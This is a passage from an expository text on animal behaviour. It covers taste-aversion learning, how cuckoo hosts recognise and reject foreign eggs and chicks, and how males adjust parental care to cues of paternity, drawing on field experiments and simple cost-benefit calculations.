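The poison is needed only to start this process. When Zimmerman and colleagues used light instead of poison to stimulate the hindbrain neurons half an hour after the drink, the mice still developed an aversion.

Animals with such a system can learn cues that their ancestors never met, such as the flavour of grape Kool-Aid. This partly meets Dretske's requirement that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting a fact. But while a mouse can learn that any number of flavours are bad, far fewer kinds of event can teach it this. The main one is feeling ill after tasting the flavour.

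### Nutrient, taste or bodily state?

The swap tests count against the idea that these motives target nutrients and poisons themselves. During the Second World War, Rzóska fed rats poisoned bait. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* reports that the survivors later refused the same bait but readily ate the same poison in a new food. However, these rats had no way to tell that the new food was dangerous, so the results fit both a rat that wants to avoid poison but can't recognise it and a rat that simply dislikes certain tastes.

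Garcia gives a reason to doubt the other possibility, that the rat cares about how it will feel and uses taste to predict it. Rats can learn that a flavour warns of shock, and they just avoid it, but when a flavour has been followed by illness, they gape at it, retch and rub their chins on the floor, as if the taste itself had become disgusting.

People can take the news test. *Classical Conditioning* reports that the psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill one night after eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. He later learned that he probably had flu, but he still found the sauce repulsive. If his aversion had been aimed at poison, or at avoiding nausea, the news should have removed it. This is one anecdote, and he may not have been entirely sure about the flu, but it fits the idea that illness changes how much a person likes a taste, not only what they believe about it. In other cases,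 human disgust can respond to news, as when someone refuses a drink after hearing what has been in the glass.

The counterfeit test gives a similar result for sweetness. Many people choose artificially sweetened drinks because they contain almost no energy, and still enjoy them, which suggests that a liking for sweetness doesn't require sugar. People can also want a nutrient itself. Someone who learns from a blood test that they lack thiamine may take tasteless pills to get it. But that motive comes from their beliefs about vitamins and health, and it need not make thiamine-rich food more appetising.

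Food motivations therefore most likely target taste. The state of the body determines how attractive a taste is, immediately for salt and through learning for thiamine and poison. Selection favoured this arrangement because it helped animals get nutrients and avoid poisons, but the appetite doesn't need to represent the nutrient or poison itself.

### Mistakes that never make the animal ill

This kind of learning works only if the hidden fact eventually affects the animal that made the choice. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo may exhaust itself, but so may one that raises a large brood of its own. The warbler can see that the cuckoo chick is enormous, but it feels nothing like nausea that would make it dislike whatever distinguished the cuckoo's egg from its own. It therefore could not learn from the results that it had made a mistake, however many cuckoos it raised.

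Mistaking a foreign egg for its own reduces a bird's reproductive success, so over many generations selection can favour birds that respond to particular signs of a foreign egg, or that learn what their own eggs look like. An animal likewise gets no bodily signal afterwards of whether the nestmate it helped was a full sibling. To treat such facts as important, an animal must inherit either a response to the right cues or a way of learning those cues that doesn't depend on finding out whether it was right.

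## Birds that reject foreign eggs and chicks

Birds have to pick out foreign eggs without ever finding out whether they were right, and biologists have proposed two rules they might use. A bird may reject any egg that differs too much from a *template*, a learned or inherited record of what its own eggs look like. Or it may compare the eggs in the nest with one another and reject the odd one out. A bird would usually reject the same egg under either rule, because a parasite normally lays only one egg in each nest.

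A bird that simply rejects the odd egg out should reject its own eggs when foreign eggs outnumber them. In *Mechanisms of Avian Egg Recognition*, Rothstein describes testing this with gray catbirds, North American songbirds that lay plain blue-green eggs. Cowbirds, which parasitise many species there, lay whitish eggs with brown and grey spots. At 17 nests, Rothstein left the catbirds with only foreign eggs, or with one catbird egg among two or more foreign ones. The catbirds threw out the foreign eggs every time, so they were not simply rejecting the odd one out.

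Oriental reed warblers can reject a foreign egg even when they have none of their own in the nest to compare it with. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put eggs into finished nests whose owners had not yet laid. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs with painted black spots. They accepted all 10 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers, so they were not simply removing anything that appeared before laying began.

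Some species do seem to compare eggs within the clutch. *Reject the odd egg* (2014) tested for both this rule and comparison with a template in ashy-throated parrotbills, a species in which different females lay eggs of distinctly different colours. According to Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, these birds combine the two rules. A male that relied only on a template might throw out his own brood after pairing with a female whose eggs didn't match it.

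### Learning the template

Rothstein tested whether catbirds learn what their eggs look like by replacing the first egg in 11 nests with a plaster cowbird egg within hours of laying. The plaster egg was gone from three nests by that afternoon, so those birds already had a template for their own eggs. Four of the 11 nests still contained it two days later. When he put a cowbird egg into nests that already held at least two catbird eggs, it lasted two days in only two of 29. Rothstein concluded that the tendency to reject is largely innate, and that a catbird learns which eggs to spare from the first ones it sees.

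One pair of catbirds seems to have learned to recognize cowbird eggs as its own. On each of the first four days of laying, Rothstein replaced the new catbird egg with a plaster cowbird egg, and the pair went on to incubate the four plaster eggs. During this time a real cowbird laid in the nest, but her egg disappeared within a day, perhaps because it did not match the plaster ones closely enough. When Rothstein later added a real catbird egg, it disappeared too. The case is suggestive but not conclusive, because he did not see what happened to either egg, and a plaster catbird egg he added next was still there four days later.

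Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, ran a similar experiment on great reed warblers in central Japan. Soon after a female laid each egg, they replaced it with a great reed warbler egg painted dark brown, until she had four brown eggs. Females that bred early in the season, which are older on average, rejected the brown eggs in 18 of 19 nests, while mid-season breeders did so in only ten of 17. The younger birds were able to reject a brown egg, but in this test they lacked experience of their own eggs. When younger birds had been able to lay normally and found just one brown egg at the end of laying, they rejected it in 12 of 13 nests.

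The researchers also returned one original egg to each female that had incubated a brown clutch for three days. Three of the four early breeders then threw out all their brown eggs within 36 hours, as if seeing their own egg had reminded them what it looked like. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did the same. None of the 12 threw out her own egg, so the young females had not replaced a template of their own eggs with one of brown eggs. They may have glimpsed their own eggs before the researchers removed the eggs, or they may have an inherited bias towards learning eggs of roughly the right kind.

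Eggs within a clutch vary, especially in young females' clutches, so a young female that fixed her template on the first egg she laid might reject some of her own later eggs. Lotem and colleagues compared photographs of the most variable natural clutches with photographs of clutches from which warblers had ejected a painted egg, and observers judged the natural clutches to be just as variable. A young female that used older birds' strict standard could therefore throw out her own darker eggs. Learning slowly avoids this, though she may accept a cuckoo's egg in the meantime.

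### Which differences count

A bird that compares eggs with a template need not respond equally to every difference. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, painted model eggs in a range of colours and put one in each of 52 American robin nests and 82 blackbird nests. Some colours fell along the natural range for birds' eggs, from blue-green to brown, and others along an unnatural range from green to purple. The researchers measured how much each model differed from the host's own eggs, in units of the smallest difference a bird's eye can detect.

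Robins rejected about 78% of the models that were browner than their own eggs but less than 1% of those that were more blue-green. Blackbirds showed a weaker bias in the same direction, rejecting 87% of the browner models and 66% of the more blue-green ones. The direction of the colour difference predicted the birds' choices much better than its total size did, and a model's position between green and purple did not predict them. Cowbird eggs are browner than robin eggs, so the robins' bias should help them reject cowbird eggs. Rothstein studied such choices in several works, including *Mechanisms of Avian Egg Recognition*. *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?* repeated another of these works, from 1982, and found that background colour was the best single predictor. It also found that robins were more likely to reject a model that differed from their own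 eggs in two or more features than in one.

If a robin cared whether an egg was its own, and could see that a very blue egg was not, it should reject that egg as readily as a brown one. A robin that was estimating the chance of parasitism might accept the very blue egg, because no local parasite lays one. The colour experiment alone does not show whether robins estimate the chance of parasitism or simply dislike brown.

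The swap test gives a clearer result. An egg from another female of the same species is as foreign as a cuckoo's, but it offers nearly the same cues as the bird's own. The Oriental reed warblers accepted all 30 such eggs, whether the researchers added them before or during laying. Great reed warblers rejected 31 of 33 eggs of their own species that had been painted dark brown. Yan and colleagues suggest that Oriental reed warblers may have a template only for their species' eggs in general. Other hosts sometimes reject even unpainted eggs of their own species. When Lotem and colleagues moved a dark great reed warbler egg into each of three pale clutches, the owners ejected it from two. In every case, though, the response followed the egg's appearance. As with any failed swap test, we don't know what the birds would have done with better information.

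### When rejecting an egg pays

A cuckoo's egg can look so much like the host's that any standard leads to mistakes. A strict bird will sometimes throw out its own eggs, and a tolerant one will sometimes raise a cuckoo. In 1989, the biologist Hudson Reeve modelled this choice as setting an *acceptance threshold*, the largest difference from the template that an animal tolerates. The best threshold depends on how often foreign individuals turn up and how much harm each kind of mistake does. As parasitism becomes more likely, the bird should tolerate less difference.

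A simple sum shows how much the risk matters. Suppose a warbler has an egg in its nest that looks slightly odd. Let *p* be the chance that a cuckoo has laid there. If one has, and the warbler decides to reject an egg, it picks the right one with probability *a* = 0.7 and saves *B* = 3 young. If no cuckoo has laid, the warbler throws out one of its own eggs and loses *C* = 1 young. Rejecting pays when

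*p* × *a* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With these numbers, 2.1*p* must exceed 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Throwing out the wrong egg from a parasitised nest adds no loss here, because the cuckoo chick would have destroyed that egg anyway.

Most warblers face a much lower risk than this. Lotem and colleagues cite British records in which cuckoos parasitise between 1% and 6% of a host species' nests overall, though the local rate can reach 20%. At 6%, rejecting the odd egg would save 0.06 × 2.1 = 0.13 young on average and lose 0.94, so the warbler should leave it alone unless there is further evidence of a cuckoo. To raise *p* from 6% to 32%, that evidence would have to be about seven and a half times as likely at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one, and the sight of a cuckoo on the nest might well be strong enough.

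In the 1980s, Nick Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into reed warbler nests in England. The warblers tended to accept models that resembled their own eggs and reject those that did not. They were more likely to reject a model if they had also seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik used the warblers' mistakes with model eggs to calculate how common parasitism must be for rejection to benefit the warblers. For a well-matched egg, they put the threshold at between 19% and 41% of nests parasitized, a range that includes the 32% from the simple calculation.

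The model that Lotem and colleagues built for great reed warblers gives a lower threshold. In their model, a bird that is willing to reject eggs makes a mistake with probability *e*, whether or not a cuckoo has laid. With a clutch of *X* eggs, accepting everything is the better policy when *e* is greater than

*p*(*X* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*X* − 2)].

If *e* is 0.3 and the clutch has four eggs, rejection is worthwhile once *p* is above 0.125. The two calculations give different thresholds because a bird at an unparasitised nest always throws out one of its own eggs in the first, but does so only 30% of the time in the second. Reducing the expected loss in the first calculation from 1 to 0.3 also gives 0.125. The higher threshold applies to a bird that is about to throw out an egg, and the lower one to a bird that inspects its eggs and usually finds nothing wrong.

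These models show only that accepting a cuckoo's egg can be the better policy. With 6% parasitism and five eggs, a young female should accept if her chance of a mistake is above about 20%, but Lotem and colleagues could not measure that chance. Hosts may instead accept cuckoo eggs because a better defence has not had time to evolve. Davies points out that some hosts accept cuckoo eggs that look very different from their own. Lack of time is a less likely explanation for the Japanese warblers, since nearly all of them could reject an egg that was different enough.

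Birds' readiness to reject eggs also seems to change over the years with the local risk of parasitism. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* compares reed warbler populations and finds more rejection where the risk is higher. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoo numbers have dropped sharply while warbler numbers have held steady. The University of Cambridge quotes Davies as saying that reed warblers there are much less likely to eject an egg than they were in the 1980s.

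### How birds respond to signs of a cuckoo

If a warbler takes account of risk, it must be able to recognise a risky situation. The sight of a cuckoo is one sign, but recognising a cuckoo depends on simpler cues. In *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats* (Trnka, Prokop and Grim, 2012), great reed warblers in Slovakia could attack either of two stuffed birds near their nests. All 17 pairs that saw a cuckoo beside a dove attacked the cuckoo more, and 71% never touched the dove. The researchers then made composite birds from parts of both species, and blacked out the yellow eyes of some cuckoos. The yellow eye mattered most, while the barred breast had only a small effect.

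A sign of danger could affect whether a bird notices a foreign egg, or what it does afterwards. Researchers can use video to separate the two, because many birds peck or touch an odd egg before deciding what to do. Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2017), in *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, found that blackbirds touched but did not eject 20% of experimental eggs. Some of these were quail eggs, which are hard for a blackbird to lift. In Daurian redstarts, a cuckoo host in China, risk seems to affect the decision itself. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, describe an earlier experiment in which every redstart that recognised a foreign egg ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but only half did when there was no risk.

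Finding one foreign egg might also make a bird more likely to reject the next. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on grey bushchats, which lay blue eggs and are common cuckoo hosts in Yunnan, China. When the researchers added a blue model egg to a nest, only one of 18 birds rejected it. Eleven other bushchats first received a white egg from another species, which they all threw out. When these birds then received the blue model, six rejected it.

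This is what the acceptance-threshold model predicts, if the white egg made the bushchats think parasitism more likely. But the second group received the blue model later in incubation, when they had spent more time with their own eggs and may have had a better template of them. Too few birds kept the white egg for Li and colleagues to check for this. A group that received only a blue model, at the same late stage, would also have helped to check it.

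Green-backed tits may apply the same standard to foreign eggs throughout nesting, even though they seem to become much stricter once incubation begins. Ye and Yang put a plain white egg into 16 nests during laying. The tits accepted every one until the clutch was complete, then rejected 15 of the 16 during incubation. In another 13 nests that received the egg only during incubation, they rejected 12. A female covers her eggs with moss while she is still laying, probably to hide them from predators, and uncovers them to incubate, so she may be unable to see the foreign egg until then.

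Other hosts ignore signs of parasitism that seem reliable. The greater honeyguide, an African brood parasite, punctures the eggs of the little bee-eater, and its chick kills any bee-eater chicks that hatch. At a site in Zambia, honeyguides visited about two-thirds of bee-eater nests, and the bee-eaters deserted just over half of those. A foreign egg on its own does not make them desert, so Tong, Horrocks and Spottiswoode (*The sight of an adult brood parasite near the nest*, 2015) tested whether they also needed to see the parasite.

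The bee-eaters mobbed a stuffed honeyguide in ten of 19 trials and a harmless barbet in none of ten, so at least some of them recognised the honeyguide as a threat. But none rejected its eggs after seeing the honeyguide, not even the five pairs that mobbed it and had a foreign egg in the nest. The only rejection followed the sight of a barbet. Tong and colleagues did not puncture any eggs, for ethical reasons, and bee-eaters may need to find punctured eggs as well as see a honeyguide before they reject. Bee-eaters nest in dark tunnels, where they probably rely mostly on touch. They also reject the whole clutch at once, so they lose far more by a mistake than a warbler does.

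The evidence on cuckoos is mixed too. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* discusses several hosts whose response to an egg depends on circumstances. But *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue*, which used continuous video of great reed warbler nests, found that rejection depended on how well the egg matched the warblers' own, not on whether they had seen the cuckoo. Hosts may get a longer look at the stuffed cuckoos used in experiments, which stay put, than at real ones, which lay quickly and leave. A single sighting may also not be enough for reed warblers. In one experiment, they rejected more eggs only if they had both seen a model cuckoo at their own nest and followed alarm calls to another on a neighbour's territory.

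### Why birds that reject eggs still feed cuckoo chicks

A reed warbler that would throw out an egg with the wrong spots will feed a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's size. The chick's rapid begging call resembles that of a whole brood, which helps it get as much food as several young warblers. But this doesn't explain why warblers haven't learned to tell cuckoo chicks from their own.

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs suggested that selection for chick rejection is weak. Once the cuckoo has hatched and emptied the nest, parents that reject it save only the effort of raising it and perhaps gain a chance to breed again. Lotem and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain why great reed warblers never reject cuckoo chicks. Egg rejection is so widespread in that species that some chick rejection should have had time to evolve too, unless the benefit is extremely small.

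Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argued that learning to recognise chicks can lead hosts to reject their own. Suppose a warbler learns what its chicks look like from its first brood. If a cuckoo parasitises that brood, the warbler sees only the cuckoo chick. It will then treat cuckoo chicks as its own and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life.

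A simplified calculation shows how bad this is. Count a successful brood as 1, let *p* be the chance of parasitism, and let *s* be the value of rejecting a cuckoo chick, measured in broods. A warbler that feeds every chick gets 1 − *p* from each later brood, on average. A warbler that learns has a 1 − *p* chance of learning the right chicks, in which case each later brood is worth 1 − *p* + *ps*. If it learns the wrong chick, later broods are worth nothing. Its average is therefore

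(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p* + *ps*).

This is more than 1 − *p* only if *s* is more than 1, so rejecting a cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than raising a whole brood. That is impossible if rejection offers at most a chance to try again. With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, the learner averages 0.855 per later brood, against 0.9 for the warbler that feeds every chick. The condition on *s* is the same at any rate of parasitism above zero and below one.

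Learning to recognise eggs is much safer. A female whose first clutch contains a cuckoo's egg normally sees her own eggs beside it. At worst she learns to accept both kinds, which leaves her no worse off than a bird that never rejects anything. Lotem's argument also predicts that hosts are more likely to recognise chicks when the parasite's young grow up alongside their own, and most known cases of chick recognition occur in such hosts.

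American coots often lay eggs in one another's nests, and the chicks grow up together. Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon reported in 2010 that coot parents learn to recognise their young from the chicks that hatch on the first day, and reject later chicks that do not match. Hatching order is a useful cue because other coots usually add their eggs after the owner has begun laying, so the owner's chicks tend to hatch first. When the researchers arranged for only foreign chicks to hatch on the first day, the parents discriminated against their own. The same mistake makes learning to recognise chicks dangerous for a cuckoo's host, but hatching order normally prevents it among coots.

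Superb fairy-wrens are harder to explain, because the cuckoo chicks that parasitise them do evict the rest of the brood. In 2003, Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported that these Australian birds abandoned 40% of nests that held a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, and every nest that held a chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally. They never deserted their own broods. The main cues appear to be that the chick is alone and that its begging call is wrong. A fairy-wren can use the first cue without learning what any chick looks like.

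The call may be another way to avoid the danger of a mother learning to recognize the wrong chick. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues found in 2012 that female fairy-wrens call to their eggs, and that the chicks later beg with a call containing part of their mother's. When the researchers moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls came to resemble the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's. Adults also responded more to the begging calls of chicks hatched in their own nest than to those of other fairy-wren chicks or cuckoos. Because the chick does the learning, the mother can't be misled by whichever chick she sees first.

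The moved eggs also serve as a swap test. A chick from another female's egg can acquire the foster mother's call, and the parents then respond to it as if it were their own. The call shows that a chick developed in their nest, and such a chick is usually but not always their offspring.

A bird can desert a cuckoo chick, and so avoid some of the harm of parasitism, without any information about whose chick it is. Some reed warblers abandon a cuckoo before it can leave the nest, yet they will accept any chick that an experimenter moves into their nest. The length of time they have been feeding the nest triggers the desertion, and a cuckoo needs feeding for much longer than a warbler's own brood.

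### An estimate of parasitism, or more cues?

The strongest argument for an internal estimate is that birds can respond differently to the same egg when the risk of parasitism changes. Reed warblers that saw a stuffed cuckoo learned nothing new about the egg's colour, but they became more likely to reject it. This resembles passing a news test. The redstarts' behaviour also fits, since many apparently recognised the foreign egg but kept it when there was no risk. If warblers combine an egg's appearance with the sight of a cuckoo and a neighbour's alarm, the simplest description may be that each sign raises or lowers one estimate of the chance of parasitism.

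Some of these signs also depend on learning. Tong and colleagues note that other hosts learn to recognise adult parasites, and suggest that the bee-eaters that ignored the honeyguide may never have encountered one. If a host can learn to treat a new kind of bird as a threat, the signs it responds to are not entirely fixed.

Alternatively, evolution may have only added more cues. Seeing a yellow-eyed bird near the nest might make a warbler more alert and therefore less tolerant of differences between eggs. This would produce nearly the same behaviour without any internal state that represents parasitism. It would be a form of robust tracking, which can make a bird harder to fool without changing what it wants.

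The search test is inconclusive here. After Zheng and colleagues added a model cuckoo egg, female redstarts looked at their eggs about 15 times in an hour, compared with nine before, and spent 24 seconds looking at them instead of 13. Those that looked more were more likely to recognise the model. They may have been trying to find out whether a cuckoo had visited, but an unusual egg might also hold a bird's attention automatically. The researchers also added the model without removing an egg, so the birds had one more egg to look at.

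If hosts do estimate whether an egg is foreign, they make little use of that estimate. Great reed warblers with a full clutch of brown eggs would have saved time by deserting at once, but in 26 of 28 cases they threw the eggs out one by one and deserted only when the nest was empty or held a single original egg. Lotem and colleagues point out that warblers never meet a wholly foreign clutch in nature, so selection has had no chance to produce a better response. But a bird that could reason from "none of these eggs is mine" could have deserted at once without selection for that specific response.

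Coots are even less consistent. In an experiment described in Science Trends' *The Push-Me-Pull-Me Allure Of Bird Eggs*, coots retrieved every parasitic egg placed just outside their nests, as they did their own eggs. Yet they reject about 40% of single parasitic eggs inside the nest. If a coot had a general belief that an egg was foreign, it should not retrieve the egg and then be inclined to throw it out. The cues that trigger rejection seem not to affect retrieval.

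A better experiment would use evidence that the birds' ancestors could not have encountered. Researchers could play an arbitrary sound to warblers shortly before foreign eggs appeared in their nests, and a different sound when none did. If the first sound later made the warblers more likely to reject a borderline egg, they would have learned a new sign of parasitism. The researchers could then play that sound repeatedly without foreign eggs to see whether the warblers stopped relying on it while still responding to a cuckoo.

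A positive result would support the view that warblers estimate the risk of parasitism, but it would not show that they care about parentage. A warbler that has seen a cuckoo may inspect its eggs more strictly, still miss the cuckoo's egg, and then feed the chick for weeks. Any estimate of the risk affects how the bird treats eggs, but has no known effect on its urge to feed what hatches.

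## Male animals and uncertain paternity

A male bird has few cues that a neighbouring male fathered a chick in his nest. Unlike a cuckoo chick, which looks wrong, the chick belongs to his own species and hatched from an egg his mate laid. Such chicks occur in most bird species that breed in pairs. A survey cited in *No Evidence for Male Retaliation in a Population* (Gyarmathy, Kopena and colleagues, 2025) found them in 76% of the species studied.

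Until the 1980s biologists usually couldn't tell who the father was either. They compared proteins that differ from one animal to another, which typically gave only a 40% to 70% chance of detecting that a male was not the father, according to *DNA fingerprinting and other methods for the study of mating success* (Burke, 1989). DNA fingerprinting, which Alec Jeffreys and colleagues introduced in 1985, did far better. A laboratory cuts an animal's DNA into fragments, sorts them by size and marks those that contain certain repeated sequences. The number of repeats varies so much between individuals that the marked fragments form an almost unique pattern of bands. Each of a chick's bands comes from one parent or the other, so any band that its mother lacks should appear in its father. Researchers could now compare the effort a male put into raising a brood with the share of the chicks he had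 fathered.

### Dunnocks and access to the female

The dunnock, a small songbird, was one of the first wild birds studied this way. A female dunnock often shares a territory with two males. The dominant (alpha) male tries to keep the beta male away from her while she is fertile, and one or both males may later feed the chicks.

Burke, Nick Davies and colleagues found that beta males fed 14 of the 17 broods in which they had fathered at least one chick, but only four of the 12 in which they had fathered none. Within a brood, a male showed no preference for his own chicks. His feeding seemed to depend on how much time he had spent alone with the female before she laid. The researchers had recorded this access for 18 beta males. All ten with a chick in the brood had spent some time alone with the female, compared with two of the eight without one. Males that had spent more time alone with her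 also did a larger share of the feeding. A male could behave this way by following the rule "help if you had her to yourself", without any information about the chicks.

A male's help doesn't always decrease gradually as his share of matings falls. Davies, Hartley and colleagues (1996), in *Female control of copulations to maximise male help*, looked at cases in which only one male fed the chicks. Male dunnocks of either rank, alpha or beta, gave full help as long as their share of matings exceeded a critical level. In the related alpine accentor, alpha males helped less when they had a smaller share, but beta males did not.

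These are correlations, and a vigorous male might both win more access and bring more food. Research on house sparrows reduces this problem by following the same male with different partners. Males brought less food after they moved from a faithful female to one prone to infidelity. But they showed no sign of adjusting their feeding between broods with the same female, so they may respond to the kind of partner they have rather than to each brood's paternity. When researchers moved other birds' chicks into a faithful female's nest, her mate worked as hard as before.

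### Sunfish that see rivals and smell their young

Bluegill sunfish allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers know which cues the fathers use and can change them one at a time. Milius explains in *Fishy Paternity Defense* that most males in the Ontario lake where Bryan Neff works mature at about seven years. Each sweeps out a nest on the lake bed, fertilises the eggs that females lay there, and guards 12,000 to 60,000 young for a week without leaving to feed. About 20% of males mature at two and never build a nest. While small, they hide nearby and dart in to fertilise eggs. When they are bigger, they enter nests by looking and acting like females.

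A nesting male can see these rivals during spawning. He cannot tell whose eggs are whose, but once they hatch he can recognise his own fry by smell. Neff, in *Decisions about parental care in response to perceived paternity*, manipulated the two cues separately. In the first experiment he set four small rivals in clear containers around each of 34 nests. The nest owner could see them, but they could not fertilise anything. In the second, he swapped about a third of the eggs in 20 nests for eggs from elsewhere. To measure care, he lowered a predatory fish in a container towards the nest and scored how fiercely the father defended it, once before the eggs hatched and once after. The average scores, from Macmillan's textbook account, were:

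| Treatment | Defence of eggs | Defence of fry |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals in view during spawning | 52 | 95 |
| No rivals in view | 80 | 90 |
| Some eggs swapped | 95 | 50 |
| No eggs swapped | 90 | 73 |

Seeing rivals made the males neglect their own eggs. After the eggs hatched and the fry smelled like their own, these males defended them as well as the control males did. The males with swapped eggs guarded the foreign eggs normally but became less protective after hatching, when some of the fry did not smell like their own. David Westneat, who also studies parental care, told Milius that this was "the best evidence to date" that fathers respond to signs of paternity.

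The same thing happens when the cuckoldry is real. *Dynamic adjustment of parental care in response to perceived paternity* reports that bluegill fathers reduced their care when they detected that they had lost paternity, and increased it when they detected that more of the brood was theirs than they had reason to expect earlier.

Neff and Sherman's *In vitro fertilization reveals offspring recognition via self referencing in a fish* examines what a father compares the smell of fry with. Neff and Sherman fertilised eggs in the laboratory, then let males choose between two sources of dripping water, one of which had held the male's own young. Nesting males distinguished between the two. They had no other fish to use as a reference, so Neff and Sherman conclude that each male compared the smell with his own. Males of the type that sneaks fertilisations and never gives care did not distinguish.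 However, in another test, with fry from wild nests, males on average spent more time near water from unrelated fry, while those with larger fat reserves tended towards water from their own.

The smell a male bluegill uses to recognize his fry is more closely tied to paternity than a male dunnock's memory of the mating period, because a fry's smell partly reflects its genes. But smell is still only a cue, since a brother's fry would presumably also smell somewhat like his own.

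### A mouse that counts days

Some males use cues that don't come from the young. Male house mice often kill newborn pups they come across. About three weeks after mating, the length of a mouse pregnancy, most males stop killing pups and begin to look after them. Many start killing again once pups from that mating would have been weaned.

In 1990 Perrigo, Bryant and vom Saal tested whether male mice measure elapsed time or count days. They kept some mated males under artificial days of 22 hours and others under days of 27 hours. After 20 ordinary days (480 hours), the first group had lived through about 22 cycles of light and dark and the second about 18. Although the same time had passed for both groups, far more of the males on long days still attacked pups. The male's nervous system apparently counts cycles of light and dark from the time he mates.

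This count does not depend on whose pups he meets. He would spare the pups even if his mate had conceived by another male, while an unmated male has no such inhibition against killing. The count works because, in the wild, a male that mated three weeks ago is more likely than usual to come across his own litter.

*Adopt, ignore, or kill* describes other such cues. Burying beetles, which raise their larvae on a dead animal, switch from killing larvae to caring for them based on how long ago they found the carcass. Male poison frogs of the species *Allobates femoralis* treat young differently depending on whether they hold the territory where they find them. A pair that laid eggs in another male's territory could exploit this rule, but territorial defence and a long courtship probably prevent it.

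### Paternity and care across species

Dunnocks and sunfish might be exceptions, since many studies of other species have found no link between paternity and care. In *Why Do Cuckolded Males Provide Paternal Care*, Griffin, Alonzo and Cornwallis (2013) combined 62 studies of 48 species, mostly birds and fish but also insects and mammals. They converted each result to a correlation between paternity and care, which is positive if males provide less care when they have fathered fewer of the young. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.68), and the correlation was positive in 81% of species. A correlation of 0.35 means that paternity accounts for about 12% of the variation in care.

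Only 44% of the studies had reported a significant effect, so counting significant results had made it seem that males rarely respond. Many of the other studies were probably too small to detect a weak effect. The correlation was about the same in experiments as in observational studies. It was much higher when researchers compared one male's broods with each other (0.74) than when they compared different males (0.31). Males in poor condition might both feed less and lose more paternity, but comparing broods of the same male largely removes that explanation for the correlation.

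Species differed widely in how much males adjusted their care, and Griffin and colleagues used Hamilton's rule to predict these differences. They measured cuckoldry by the share of broods with more than one father, and the harm from caring by how strongly care was associated with lower breeding success later. The two measures together predicted how much males adjusted their care, though neither predicted much alone. Males adjusted most in species where cuckoldry was common and caring did more harm to their later breeding. Both are true of burying beetles, whose males spend less time with a brood if they have been cuckolded. Male tree swallows respond only weakly because, although females often mate with other males, caring for a brood does little harm to a male's future breeding. How much the young benefited from a father's care made no detectable difference.

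The combined effect of cost and cuckoldry explained 13% of the variation between species, and its interval, from 0.01 to 0.22, barely excluded zero. The figures on cost and adjustment came from different studies. Griffin and colleagues had cost figures for only half the species and filled the gaps with the average. The overall tendency for males to adjust is therefore better established than the explanation of why some species adjust more.

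### Males that do not respond

Gyarmathy and colleagues looked for the same response in collared flycatchers in Hungary. In 2017 and 2018 they moved two-day-old chicks between groups of three nests, so that every pair raised chicks from the other two nests and none of its own. A male therefore could not learn anything about the paternity of his original brood from the chicks he was feeding. If males with unfaithful partners fed less, they would have to be responding to something they had noticed earlier, such as the female's absences.

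Of the 44 original broods in the analysis, 28 contained at least one chick sired by another male. The males from those broods fed their foster chicks as often as the rest did, regardless of the proportion of their original brood sired by other males. Only the number of chicks in the nest made a difference, with larger broods getting more visits. The researchers couldn't rule out that cuckolded males brought worse food or guarded the nest less.

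In a Swedish population of the same species, males did feed their broods less after experimenters reduced their certainty of paternity. Cuckoldry affected 33% of broods there, compared with 64% in Hungary. If anything, the 2013 comparison would suggest the opposite pattern, unless caring for young is a greater burden on the Swedish males. Gyarmathy and colleagues suggest that where many males are away seeking other females, they see too little of their own partners to judge their paternity.

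Results for reed buntings are just as inconsistent. *Paternal investment inversely related to degree of extra-pair paternity* (1994) reported that, among 12 pairs that each raised two broods in one season, males usually gave more care to the brood with the smaller proportion of other males' chicks. A Swiss study of 14 males also found an effect, but a Dutch study of ten did not, although cuckoldry was about as common there as in the 1994 study. The Swiss researchers suggested that the results might differ because food supply, and so how demanding care is, varied between populations, but with so few birds in each study, the difference might also be due to chance.

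Studies of two fish and a bird also found no clear link between paternity and how males treated the young in their nests. *Nest defense in the face of cuckoldry* studied 30 pairs of a cichlid fish in which males had fathered anything from none to all of the fry they guarded. A male's share of the defence was not clearly related to his share of paternity. Males mostly responded to threats to their territory, which they need for future breeding. *Water mold infection but not paternity induces selective filial cannibalism* found that male gobies, which sometimes eat eggs in their own nests, did not selectively eat those fertilised by other males. The eggs may have been too young to smell of their fathers. *Paternity and paternal behaviour in the red-winged blackbird, Agelaius phoeniceus* found that a male's total feeding effort was unrelated to his average paternity.

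### When care pays

A simple calculation shows why selection might favour a male that raises other males' young. Suppose his care saves two young that would otherwise die, and costs him 0.8 of his own future young. If he fathered a share *p* of the brood, he saves 2*p* of his own, so care pays when

2*p* > 0.8, or *p* > 0.4.

A male should stay with a brood if he sired half of it and leave if he sired a quarter, provided he can tell the difference.

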